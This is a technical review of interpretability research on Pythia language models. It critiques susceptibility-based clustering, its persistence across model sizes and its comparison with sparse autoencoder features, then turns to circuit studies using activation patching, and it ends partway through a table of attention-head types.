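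| Newline | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Call this table $M$. The decomposition first multiplies each column by the square root of the context's frequency, here $1/\sqrt{3}$. The squares of the singular values are then the eigenvalues of

$$\frac{1}{3}MM^T = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 5/4 & 1/4 \\ 1/4 & 5/4 \end{pmatrix},$$

which are 1/2 and 1/3. The singular values are therefore $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ and $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$.

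The first mode has the token pattern $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and weights all three contexts equally. It represents what the contexts share, which is that a capitalised word or a newline comes next. The second mode has the token pattern $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the context pattern $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. It represents the contrast between the two continuations, and the third context has zero weight. Adding the two modes reproduces the table. In the capital context, the first mode contributes 1/2 to each continuation. The second adds 1/2 to the capitalised word and subtracts 1/2 from the newline, which gives 1 and 0.

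An example's propensity $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ multiplies the context's weight in mode $\alpha$ by the token's weight in mode $\beta$. After undoing the scaling by frequency, the context weights are 1, 1 and 1 for the first mode and about 1.22, −1.22 and 0 for the second. The propensities are then:

| Context and token | $s_{11}$ | $s_{12}$ | $s_{21}$ | $s_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital context, capitalised word | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
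| Newline context, newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Either context, capitalised word | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Either context, newline | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

Gordon and colleagues prove that an example's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum, with its propensities as the weights:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

Here $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the vector of the components' responses to one pair of modes. It depends on the model but not on the example, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every example. So examples with similar propensities get similar vectors.

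A fourth context could be a full stop in an unrelated paragraph, also always followed by a capitalised word. A context's weight in each of these modes depends only on the probabilities of what comes next, so the new context has the same weights as the capital context. When followed by a capitalised word, it has the same four propensities, even if the two paragraphs have no other words in common. In this sense, the two tokens follow their contexts "for similar reasons". The full sum also includes context patterns with a singular value of zero, which separate contexts with identical continuations, so the two vectors are close only if the components respond weakly to those patterns.

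Examples that are close together can still have different propensities, because each vector has just 32 numbers and text contains far more modes. Gordon and colleagues also suggest that a simple cluster forms when its examples share one dominant mode, which requires the mixed propensities, such as $s_{12}$, to be small. In the toy example, the mixed propensities are as large as the others, and without them the first two rows of the table would be identical.

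Pythia-14M has separate clusters for the two continuations. After a full stop, one contains mostly "These", another contains words such as "However" and "Therefore", and a third contains newlines. But the toy example came from these clusters, so the match doesn't test the theory. A direct test would need the modes of real text, which nobody can compute because the full set of probabilities is unknown. Fixed phrases offer some indirect support. The simplest possible mode is a pair of tokens that occur only together, and more than twenty clusters correspond to a phrase such as "United States" or "based on".

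### Turning vectors into a graph

Gordon and colleagues took 60,000 examples from each of 13 parts of the Pile, including court opinions and computer-generated maths problems. The maths problems therefore make up as large a share of the sample as general web pages, which probably helps explain why so many clusters are about such problems.

The result is a table of 780,000 rows and 32 columns. They first rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no component dominates the distances. Then they subtract each row's mean from that row's values, which leaves only the differences between components. For example, a row with the values 3, 1 and 2 and a row with the values 5, 3 and 4 both become 1, −1 and 0.

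Without this second adjustment, distances would mostly reflect variation that all components share. The first principal component alone accounts for 71% of the variance in Pythia-14M. The shared variation may still be meaningful. In the 3M model, Baker and colleagues found that it distinguished the ends of words from their beginnings, which they took as a sign that the model had learned to divide text into words. Subtracting row means removes any such pattern from the clusters.

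Each example then becomes a node in a graph, connected to the 45 examples with the closest vectors. The weight of the connection between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their vectors and $\sigma_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its 45th-nearest neighbour. Scaling by local distances lets nodes in sparse regions have strong connections too.

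### Conductance

For a group of nodes $S$ and the rest of the graph, $\bar S$, the formula for conductance is

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min(\mathrm{vol}(S),\ \mathrm{vol}(\bar S))}.$$

The numerator is the total weight of connections between the group and the rest of the nodes. A node's degree is the total weight of its connections, and a group's volume is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Conductance is near 0 when almost all of a group's connections are internal and 1 when none are.

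Take a graph of six nodes in which A, B and C are all connected to one another, as are D, E and F, and a single connection joins C to D. Every connection has a weight of 1, so C and D have a degree of 3 and the others have a degree of 2. Growing a group from A gives:

| Group | Connections leaving | Volume of group | Volume of rest | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| A, B | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
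| A, B, C | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.14 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The triangle A, B, C has the lowest conductance, and it is the group a person would pick out by eye. An unconnected pair such as A and E has a conductance of 1 because all four of its connections lead outside the pair.

### Searching for groups

The graph's 780,000 nodes form far too many possible groups to check them all, so Gordon and colleagues use personalised PageRank to propose candidates. It is based on a random walk that starts at a chosen node, the seed, and follows connections at random, with heavier ones more likely. At each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of jumping back to the seed. A node's score is the share of time the walk spends there. The algorithm approximates these scores and gives a positive one to about 10,000 nodes. It then ranks those nodes by score and cuts the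 list at the point that gives the lowest conductance, as in the table above.

Most seeds fall in one large, dense mass of examples with no clear boundary. A group that grows outwards through such a mass gains internal connections faster than external ones, so the best cut includes nearly everything the walk reached. To get past this, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random seed from the examples not yet removed and find its lowest-conductance group.
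2. If the group contains more than 99% of the nodes with a positive score, treat it as part of the dense mass and remove all of those nodes.
3. If it contains fewer than 20 nodes, treat the seed as an isolated point and remove only that.
4. Otherwise, record the group as a cluster and remove its nodes.
5. Stop when less than 0.1% of the examples remain.

The first rounds remove the dense mass, and later seeds come from the smaller groups around it. The clusters contain 976 examples on average, or about 498,000 in total, so at least a third of the 780,000 examples belong to no cluster. The method reveals little about how the model handles them. The proportion could be higher if clusters overlap. Gordon and colleagues say each example belongs to exactly one cluster, but their published steps only stop a removed example from becoming a seed, and it could still join a later cluster.

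### What the clusters contain

The clusters cover grammar, mathematical notation, program code, document formatting and fixed phrases. The best evidence that they reflect more than the identity of the token is that one token can appear in different clusters depending on its role, as the asterisk does. Other examples are:

| Token | One cluster | Another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | Before a function's argument, as in f(x) | Before a multiple-choice label, as in (a) |
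| `.` | Decimal point | End of a statement in a maths problem |
| `$` | Start of a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language | End of a formula in LaTeX |
| `00` | Minutes in a time | Part of a hexadecimal number in code |

Baker and colleagues had already seen simpler cases in the 3M model. For one head, susceptibilities for the token "to" in scientific papers fell into two groups, one for the ordinary word and one for the LaTeX command that draws an arrow. *Interesting examples*, a web page of notes on plots of susceptibility vectors, lists sentence openings, tab characters and multiplication signs among the groups visible in both the 3M model and Pythia-14M. This overlap is interesting because the two models have different architectures, but it was judged by eye from the plots.

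Other clusters group different tokens with the same role. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains the digits 4 to 7 as exponents. Opening and closing double quotation marks fall into separate clusters, and one of the closing clusters groups several forms of the mark, such as a comma followed by a quotation mark.

Some clusters also seem to form sequences. In web-page code, there are clusters for a tag's opening angle bracket, name, attributes, and closing bracket, and then for the parts of the matching end tag. Gordon and colleagues call clusters linked when examples from one often occur in the context of another. They identify these sequences from what the clusters contain and don't report how often the links occur.

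Gordon and colleagues describe even their most abstract clusters, such as superlative adjectives or words like "thus" and "hence", as "still quite low-level". None of the examples they highlight requires understanding what a passage is about.

### How the labels were made and checked

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a description of each cluster, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the descriptions by hand. One cluster has no description, and another has only "Not clear". The paper labels at least one cluster inconsistently, as fraction bars in one place and as the digits after them in another.

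The paper's main text refers to a check of 30 randomly chosen clusters, but the appendix it cites describes a check of twelve clusters, only some of them chosen at random. Gordon and colleagues picked the others for their variety of tokens or as illustrations of grammar or meaning. They took 30 random examples from each cluster and marked whether each example fitted the cluster's theme. In seven clusters, including all the randomly chosen ones, more than 90% of the examples fitted. The worst result was for a cluster of capital letters, mostly in names, where 15 of 27 examples fitted.

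These percentages leave out examples marked as unclear. For the cluster of months and seasons, 24 of the 26 clear examples fitted and another four were unclear, so the figure falls from 92% to 80% if the unclear ones count as misses. One theme was also broader than the original label, which describes the contents of closing tags in web pages. The check also accepted the letter "b" in citation codes.

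A high score is easier to get when every example ends in the same token. In the cluster for "be" in "to be", 29 of 30 examples fitted the description, but a text search for "to be" would do at least as well. The check doesn't compare the clusters with groups formed by such a search. It also doesn't measure how many of the examples matching a description are in the cluster, and the "to be" cluster has only 330 members.

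Some clusters have identical or nearly identical descriptions. Two are both labeled as closing angle brackets after tag names in code. They may differ in a way the label doesn't capture, or the algorithm may have split one pattern in two. Gordon and colleagues found their results robust to reasonable changes in the settings, but they note that different settings could move the boundaries between clusters. Pythia-14M could therefore have fewer than 510 distinct patterns, or more if the dense mass contains patterns that this method can't separate.

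## The 14M model's clusters measured in larger models

Gordon and colleagues looked for the 510 clusters in five larger Pythia models (31M, 70M, 160M, 410M and 1.4B). For each model, they computed new susceptibility vectors for the same 780,000 examples and connected each example to the 45 others with the closest vectors. They kept each cluster's members from Pythia-14M and changed only the connections. A cluster's conductance, the share of its connections that lead outside it, would therefore stay low if the larger model still responded similarly to the cluster's members.

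Gordon and colleagues report that the clusters' conductance was "significantly below 1" in all five larger models, while random sets of examples scored about 1. They plotted each cluster's conductance in a larger model against its conductance in Pythia-14M, and took low values in both models as the sign that a pattern persists. They set no cut-off for "low" and give no average score or breakdown by type of cluster. They conclude that the clusters reflect structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to.

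### Why random groups score almost 1

A random group scores almost 1 in any graph of this size. Suppose someone picks $m$ examples at random from $N$. A connection from one member could lead to any of the other $N-1$ examples, and only $m-1$ of those are in the group, so the expected conductance is about

$$1 - \frac{m-1}{N-1}.$$

With $N = 780{,}000$, a random group the size of the average cluster (976 examples) should score 0.999, and one the size of the large preposition cluster (7,071 examples) should score 0.991. Chance variation has little effect on these scores. A random group of 976 has about 44,000 connections to nearest neighbours, of which about 55 should be internal, and even doubling that number would only lower the score to 0.9975.

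The formula gives the same result whatever the vectors contain, even if the graph is built from random numbers or an untrained network. The random sets therefore show how a group scores when its members have nothing in common. Almost any resemblance between members will bring the score below that, whether or not it has to do with how the model works.

Scores between 0 and 1 are also ambiguous. If a larger model merges two equally large clusters from Pythia-14M into one undivided group, about half of each cluster's neighbours belong to the other cluster, and both score 0.5. If it merges ten equal clusters, each scores 0.9. All of these scores are well below the random baseline, even though the larger model no longer distinguishes the clusters. Such merging would count against the quantization model, which predicts that a larger model keeps a smaller one's skills, so it matters whether a typical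 cluster scores 0.1 or 0.9.

### Examples that end in the same token

The most obvious similarity between members of a cluster is their final token. Gordon and colleagues report that the tokens in a cluster have an average entropy of 1.23, about the same as a group of two or three equally common tokens, so most clusters contain little variety.

A calculation shows how far this could lower the scores. Suppose a larger model's vectors reflected the final token and nothing else. All $M$ examples of that token would then be equally close to one another. A cluster containing $m$ of them would have a conductance of about

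$$1 - \frac{m-1}{M-1}.$$

If the sample has 1,000 examples of the token, a cluster containing 300 of them scores 0.70, and one containing 900 scores 0.10. Both scores are well below 1, even though this imaginary model ignores context.

A token-matched control would address this. For each cluster, a researcher would draw a random set of examples with the same final tokens in the same proportions and measure that set's conductance in the larger model's graph. The evidence for persistence would then be the difference in conductance between the cluster and its matched set. For the asterisk, this would test whether Pythia-1.4B still separates multiplication signs from Markdown emphasis or only separates asterisks from other tokens.

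Even then, the results for some clusters would be inconclusive. For example, two of the 510 clusters consist of "States" after "United". If nearly every "States" in the sample follows "United", there are hardly any other examples to compare them with.

Matching on the final token also doesn't control for the words just before it. The cluster for "be" in "to be" could score lower than a random set of "be" examples because its members share two tokens and the others share only one. A stricter control matches the last two or three tokens (an n-gram). For a cluster defined by a fixed phrase, this control would probably score the same as the cluster, and persistence would mean only that the larger model also responds to the phrase. The comparison is more informative for clusters that combine different tokens in one role, such as "thus", "therefore" and "hence". If these clusters score lower than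 their n-gram-matched sets in the 1.4B model, that model groups examples by something other than the last few tokens.

Gordon and colleagues showed that Pythia-14M separates different uses of the same token, but they didn't repeat that analysis on the larger models' graphs. On those graphs, they measured only the conductance of the 510 clusters.

### The same examples and the same training text

Using the same 780,000 examples at every size makes the comparison exact, but it also repeats any peculiarities of the sample. The computer-generated maths problems follow a few formats, and the Enron emails repeat the same headers. Some clusters exist because of this kind of repetition. One contains the comma between addresses in Enron mailing lists, and another contains the letter D in calls to a function named DSP16. Almost any network will give similar vectors to near-copies of one passage, so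 they will stay close together at every size.

A researcher could draw a new sample, leave out documents that resemble the old ones, and use Pythia-14M to assign the new examples to the existing clusters. Checking whether the new members also stay together in the larger models would distinguish patterns that recur across the Pile from accidents of one sample, but it would not remove the effect of shared tokens.

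The Pythia models train on the same text in the same order, but *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) points out that models at the same step can differ in loss, computation used and progress in training.

A pattern may persist at 1.4B only because it is so common in the Pile that any model trained on the Pile would respond to it. The training data would then explain why the clusters persist across Pythia models, but the result would be weaker evidence about models trained on other text. Gordon and colleagues list the restriction to Pythia and the Pile among their limitations.

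EleutherAI's checkpoints from before training make it easy to test whether the clusters depend on training at all. The theory behind susceptibilities predicts that an untrained model will respond very weakly to patterns in the data. However, Gordon and colleagues rescale every component's susceptibilities to the same standard deviation before measuring distances, which makes weak responses as large as strong ones. If those responses depend on the token's identity, the clusters may still stay separate from other tokens, and conductance may not be high. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find readable structure in untrained networks, so finding it here would not be a surprise.

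Measuring the conductance of the 510 clusters in the nine retrained versions of Pythia-14M from *PolyPythias* would show how much of the clustering is lost when only the seed changes. This would give a baseline for the larger models. If the clusters score 0.45 in Pythia-1.4B, a score of 0.4 in a retrained 14M model would mean that size makes hardly any difference, and a score of 0.1 would mean that it makes a large one.

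Gordon and colleagues' paper introducing the clusters has since appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Its abstract gives the same main findings as the January preprint and mentions none of these controls. The preprint uses random sets as the only null control for the comparison across model sizes.

### Clusters found afresh at each size

Gordon and colleagues also ran their clustering algorithm on each larger model's own graph, without reference to the 510 clusters, and found fewer clusters in every larger model. The table lists the results and settings that changed between models, including $n\beta$, the weight of the loss in the sampler.

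| Model | Components, and so numbers per example | $n\beta$ | Steps between draws | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 32 | 3 | 55 | 510 |
| 31M | 56 | 3 | 120 | 358 |
| 70M | 56 | 3 | 200 | 254 |
| 160M | 158 | 3 | 140 | 311 |
| 410M | 410 | 10 | 160 | 241 |
| 1.4B | 410 | 10 | 160 | 249 |

Almost all the clusters from larger models had a recognisable theme, and most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lower counts. Larger models have more weights, which makes it harder to draw a representative sample of nearby settings. They also have more components, so the vectors are longer and the distances between them tend to be noisier. A larger model may also respond to more modes at once, which would blur the boundaries between clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders,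 might recover overlapping patterns that clustering misses.

The table is evidence against vector length as the main cause. The 31M and 70M models both have 56 numbers per example, yet the cluster count falls from 358 to 254. The 160M model has almost three times as many numbers per example as the 70M model, and it has more clusters. Model size doesn't predict the count well either. Pythia-1.4B has four times as many non-embedding parameters as Pythia-410M but only eight more clusters, with the same number of layers and heads and the same sampler settings. Most of the fall happens between the 14M and 70M models.

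Part of the drop in the count may be an artefact of clusters that the algorithm split in Pythia-14M. For example, three of the 510 have nearly identical descriptions about the exponentiation operator. If the algorithm finds only one such cluster in a larger model, the count drops by two even though no structure is lost. The algorithm also starts its searches from randomly chosen examples, and Gordon and colleagues give only one count per model. Repeated runs on the same graph would show whether a difference like 254 against 311 is larger than the variation between runs.

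These counts can't show whether larger models add rare skills, as the quantization model predicts. A group needs at least 20 examples to count as a cluster, or about one in every 39,000 in the sample, so a skill that helps with one token in a million wouldn't form a cluster however well the model had learned it. The lattice account predicts that common clusters divide into finer parts, which should be large enough to find. This suggests that larger models should have more clusters, but every larger size had fewer. That is only weak evidence against the lattice account as long as worse sampling could produce the same fall.

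Gordon and colleagues raised the sampler setting $n\beta$ from 3 to 10 for the two largest models and kept $\gamma$, the pull towards the trained weights, at 300 throughout. A difference between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M could therefore come from the sampler. Running Pythia-14M with $n\beta = 10$ would show how much the setting matters, and would take much less compute than another run on a large model. At 410M and 1.4B, each run used ten machines with four high-end GPUs apiece for up to five days.

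### Measuring only from small to large

The conductance test starts from the small model's clusters, so it can only detect structure that Pythia-14M already has. If Pythia-1.4B grouped passages by the speaker's attitude and Pythia-14M did not, all 510 clusters could still have low conductance scores in the larger model, but the test would miss the new grouping.

The reverse test would measure the conductance of Pythia-1.4B's 249 clusters in the 14M graph. A low score would mean that the small model already grouped those examples together, and a high score would mean that the grouping exists only in the larger model, although a researcher would have to check that it reappears when the sampler runs again. Gordon and colleagues say that most of the larger models' patterns were familiar, which suggests many low scores. However, they judged this by reading the clusters and don't report how much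 the memberships overlap.

A table of overlaps would also show whether clusters merge in the larger model. For each cluster in Pythia-1.4B, it would list how many members came from each of the 14M model's 510 clusters. A Pythia-1.4B cluster that takes most of its members from three of the 510 would be a merger. If one of the 510 has its members spread across several Pythia-1.4B clusters, that would be a split. Both groupings cover the same examples, so the table would need no new sampling.

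### Matches with sparse autoencoder features

Gordon and colleagues also compared the 510 clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders. This is a comparison across both methods and sizes, because the clusters come from Pythia-14M and the features from Pythia-70M. No trained autoencoders were available for the smaller model. They used three existing ones, for layers 2 to 4 of the residual stream, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features. For each cluster they followed these steps:

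1. Sample up to 30 examples and run Pythia-70M on the text around each, starting 30 tokens before the target token.
2. Count a feature as unusually active on an example if its activation at the target is at least 0.1 and reaches the top tenth of its values in that stretch of text.
3. Rank the features by their average activation at the target, and take the first that is unusually active on at least 80% of the examples.
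4. Measure how often the same feature is unusually active on examples from 20 other clusters, chosen at random.

By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a matching feature. Almost all matching features are active on less than 5% of examples from other clusters. One fires on 93% of sampled examples from a cluster of opening brackets after function names, and on 4% of examples from elsewhere. Another fires on 90% of the "True" and "False" answers to maths problems, and on 0.2% of examples from elsewhere.

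The comparison makes matches too easy. A susceptibility concerns how well the model predicts a token from the text before it, but the autoencoder reads the residual stream at the token's own position, after the model has received that token as input. A feature that only detects opening brackets can therefore match a cluster of opening brackets, even if the cluster is defined by their use in functions. The check against other clusters wouldn't catch this, since most of those end in different tokens.

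Some features match several of Pythia-14M's clusters. One feature matches four clusters of the word "and", and another matches four clusters of the pronoun "I". Each of these features covers examples that Pythia-14M's clusters separate. Other matches are harder to explain. One feature in layer 3 matches five clusters, including "Let" at the start of maths problems, the word "usepackage" in LaTeX documents and a separator in Enron email addresses. A feature in layer 4 matches negations after pronouns, hyphens in dates and two types of line break in legal text. So the 259 matches involve fewer than 259 features, and some of those features probably respond to something broader than the cluster descriptions.

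A missing match is also hard to interpret, because the autoencoder may have failed to learn the feature, the feature may be in another layer, or Pythia-70M may not have it. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the rate. Their method assigns each example to a single cluster, but several features are usually active on one token, so a cluster may reflect a combination that no single feature captures.

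They justify using the 70M model by citing the conductance result, which they take as evidence that the clusters remain coherent in larger models. The claim that the two methods agree therefore depends on the claim that the clusters persist, so it would be circular to cite the matches as support for persistence. The matches could serve as a separate test of whether examples that Pythia-14M groups together share a feature in Pythia-70M. That test needs the same token-matched control as the conductance test. A match would support persistence if the feature fired on the cluster's opening brackets but not on other opening brackets.

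Existing results alone can also be used to check whether both methods pick up the same structure in Pythia-70M. If they do, the 259 matched clusters should have lower conductance in its graph than the other 251. The comparison should be between clusters with a similar variety of tokens, since a shared token could improve both scores.

### What plain random noise finds

Susceptibilities are supposed to depend on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, that is, on which changes to the weights raise the loss and which don't. Gordon and colleagues tested this in Pythia-14M by setting $n\beta$ to zero, so that the loss no longer affects the sampler, which just adds the same amount of Gaussian noise to every weight. They computed the same covariances from these draws and repeated the clustering.

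| Pythia-14M | Usual sampler | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average number of examples | 976 | 567 |
| Average token entropy | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Variance along the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

With plain noise, the components' responses are much more alike than with the usual sampler, so they provide less information for distinguishing examples. Some distinctions that depend on context disappear, such as the one between opening and closing quotation marks. The usual sampler also produces several clusters for the angle bracket that opens an HTML tag, while plain noise produces a cluster only for the `</` that begins a closing tag.

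This is good evidence that the loss affects the draws in Pythia-14M and that its influence improves the clusters. But even without the loss, noise around the trained weights yields 288 clusters, more than the usual sampler finds in Pythia-70M, Pythia-410M or Pythia-1.4B. Finding clusters with sensible themes is therefore weak evidence that the sampler has captured the shape of the loss in a larger model.

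This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the noise's shape, because removing the loss term also lets the weights move further in directions that damage the model. The noise may do worse because of that extra damage. Scaling the Gaussian noise to raise the average loss by the same amount as the usual draws would remove this difference.

Gordon and colleagues ran this baseline only on Pythia-14M. It would be more informative at 1.4B, where there are about half as many clusters as in the small model. If plain noise also gave about 249 clusters at that size, the loss would probably have little influence on the draws there. One could also measure the conductance of the 510 clusters in the noise-based graph of Pythia-14M. If it is as low as in the larger models, the persistence result provides little evidence about the shape of the loss in any of them.

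### How far sampling moves the weights of a billion-parameter model

The most direct evidence about sampling in larger models comes from Pythia-1B, which Gordon and colleagues did not include. Ji and colleagues wanted to estimate the local learning coefficient, a number that reflects how many independent directions in weight space the data constrains. The standard method samples nearby weights with Langevin dynamics, which is also used to estimate susceptibilities, and averages the rise in loss. They tested this method on a bracket-matching task, where they had already identified a circuit by intervention.

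To judge how far is too far, they defined a region in which the model's predictions stay almost the same. Inside it, the average divergence between old and new predictions is at most 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the loss changes by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points. They also limited how far the weights themselves could move. Then they added random noise to one component at a time, at many checkpoints, and checked how often all of their draws stayed inside the region:

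| Noise, as a share of the typical size of a weight | Cases with every draw inside the region |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 99.96% |
| 5% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 52% |
| 40% | 18% |

Langevin dynamics had moved each weight by several times its typical size, both with Ji and colleagues' own settings and with standard ones. That is at least ten times the 10–20% at which draws, in many cases, began to leave the region.

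Their settings differ from those of Gordon and colleagues. For a single head, Ji and colleagues used a pull of $\gamma = 0.012$, against 300, and they didn't adapt the step size to each weight. On paper, a pull 25,000 times as strong should keep the draws much closer. But their runs were short, with 160 updates for a head, and the pull had little time to act. What limited the movement was the number of steps. Each update adds noise with a variance equal to the step size of $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, so after 160 updates the noise alone has moved a weight by about

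$$\sqrt{160 \times 2.5 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 0.063.$$

Gordon and colleagues ran each chain for 16,000 updates on Pythia-1.4B, which is probably enough for the weights to spread as far as the pull allows. With a pull of $\gamma = 300$ and no influence from the loss, that distance is $1/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.058$. The two procedures could therefore move the weights by about the same distance, despite the very different values of $\gamma$. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have residual streams of the same width, so their weights are probably of similar size. This estimate is rough, because the loss term holds some weights closer to their trained values and adapting the step size changes how quickly each weight spreads. Still, it is a reason to doubt that $\gamma = 300$ solves the problem at 1.4B.

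The problem may be less serious in Pythia-14M, because narrow networks usually have larger weights and a movement of 0.058 disturbs them proportionally less. If so, the draws would get worse as the models grow, and that alone could reduce the number of clusters.

### Why a stronger pull doesn't solve the problem

A simple case shows why Ji and colleagues' draws reflected only the pull once it was strong enough to preserve the predictions. Suppose the loss rises quadratically along some direction with curvature $\mu$. The draws then have a variance along it of

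$$\frac{1}{n\beta\,\mu + \gamma}.$$

The loss influences the draws where $n\beta\,\mu$ is large compared with $\gamma$, where $\mu$ is the curvature. With the settings for Pythia-1.4B, $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, the two are equal at a curvature of 30. Suppose a typical weight has a size of 0.02, as the distances above imply if "several times" means about three. To keep the noise to a tenth of that, $\gamma$ would have to be $1/0.002^2 = 250{,}000$. The loss would then matter as much as the pull only at a curvature of 25,000. In all flatter directions, the sampler would mostly just add Gaussian noise.

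For susceptibilities, this would mean a return to the baseline that Gordon and colleagues tested in Pythia-14M. The samples come from a damaged model if the pull is weak and are close to plain noise if it is strong.

Raising the loss weight $n\beta$ together with $\gamma$ should in principle avoid both problems. Ji and colleagues tried this on seven components, with loss weights up to a million. In the range that preserved predictions, where separate chains agreed, the draws were still determined almost entirely by the pull. At the highest loss weights, where the loss should have dominated, the chains failed the agreement checks. Ji and colleagues instead calculated the curvature directly, which gives most of the learning coefficient without sampling. Susceptibilities would need their own version of that calculation.

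### What this means for the clusters

The results of Ji and colleagues don't show that the clusters in Pythia-1.4B are wrong, because they did not compute susceptibilities. A learning coefficient is an average rise in loss for one component, whereas a susceptibility is a covariance, which depends on whether the loss on one example rises and falls with the overall loss. Draws that give a misleading average could still put similar examples close together. For example, if two tokens depend on the same heads, the loss on both might well rise when those heads are heavily damaged.

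The distant draws may contain some useful information. During training, Pythia-1B gradually comes to represent how far back the last unmatched opening bracket is. Estimates from distant draws followed the growth of this signal, with a partial rank correlation of 0.46, while none of the measurements inside the region did. But the distant estimates mostly reflected a trend that all components shared. Gordon and colleagues subtract each example's average over components before clustering, which would remove a shared trend from their vectors, and what remained could be noisy.

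In the 3M-parameter model of Baker and colleagues, susceptibilities separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest, which is the evidence that susceptibilities reflect a known mechanism. The vectors from Pythia-1.4B come with no comparable check. Ji and colleagues cite Urdshals and colleagues (2026), who applied learning coefficients to Pythia models of up to 6.9B parameters, but a learning coefficient doesn't sort examples into groups, so that work doesn't extend the cluster test beyond 1.4B.

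A researcher could settle much of this by measuring how much each draw changes each Pythia model's predictions, then rebuilding the graphs from draws that change them by equally small amounts. If the 510 clusters still beat their token-matched sets in the 1.4B model, neither damage to the model nor token identity would explain the result.

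## Circuits traced by intervention at several sizes

Circuit studies look directly for the parts of a larger model that produce its answer, which coherent clusters don't reveal. These studies change the output of one component at a time and measure how the answer changes.

### Patching with John and Mary

The best-studied task for this purpose is indirect object identification. A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the model converts them into probabilities.

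Activation patching tests one component at a time. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save every component's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with a different answer. Here, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John".
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give one component its output from the corrupted run.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original sentence and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching one head during the original run lowers it from 3 to 1, that head accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the two sentences. This tests whether the model needs the component. A researcher can also restore one original output during the corrupted run, which tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back.

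A head can affect the answer directly or through later heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to separate these effects in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. To measure how head A affects head B, a researcher replaces A's output with the one it produces on a corrupted sentence, holds the other heads at their original outputs, and records what B computes. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence again, inserting the recorded value at B and letting the rest of the model run normally. Any change in the answer must come from A's effect on B.

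The search works backwards from the answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeats it in GPT-2 Medium, in three rounds:

1. Patching the paths from heads to the final scores finds name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the last position.
2. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where they attend, finds S-inhibition heads. The S stands for the subject, John.
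3. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, which determine what they write, finds induction heads and duplicate-token heads. Both respond to the second "John".

The model detects the repeated name, steers the name mover heads' attention away from it, and copies the other name. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that the steering signal in GPT-2 Small mostly encodes whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.

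### Four tasks from 70M to 2.8B

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, carried out the first systematic study of circuits across Pythia sizes. They used four tasks that researchers had already studied in other models:

| Task | Example | Correct continuation | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary", not "John" | 70 |
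| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he", not "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | A number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are", not "is" | 200 |

The first two tasks use the logit difference. The others have several correct answers, so they use the total probability of correct continuations minus the total probability of incorrect ones.

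Tigges and colleagues measured performance in models of up to 12B parameters and searched for circuits in models from 70M to 2.8B, at every saved checkpoint. Patching each connection separately would have taken too long, so they used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates from gradients how much the task score would change if a connection carried its corrupted value. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried corrupted values. Bayat Makou and colleagues object that this method can select connections that don't join up into a working circuit.

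By the end of training, all models except the 70M performed about equally well on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the 410M to 2.8B models learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as fast as the 160M.

Four kinds of attention head appeared in the circuits for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, at similar points in training across sizes:

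| Kind of head | What it does | When it forms |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and makes it more likely | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Makes the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time |
| Name mover | Attends to the correct name and copies it | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
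| Copy suppression | Makes a word less likely if it appeared earlier and the model already expects it | In the same period, with varying speed and strength |

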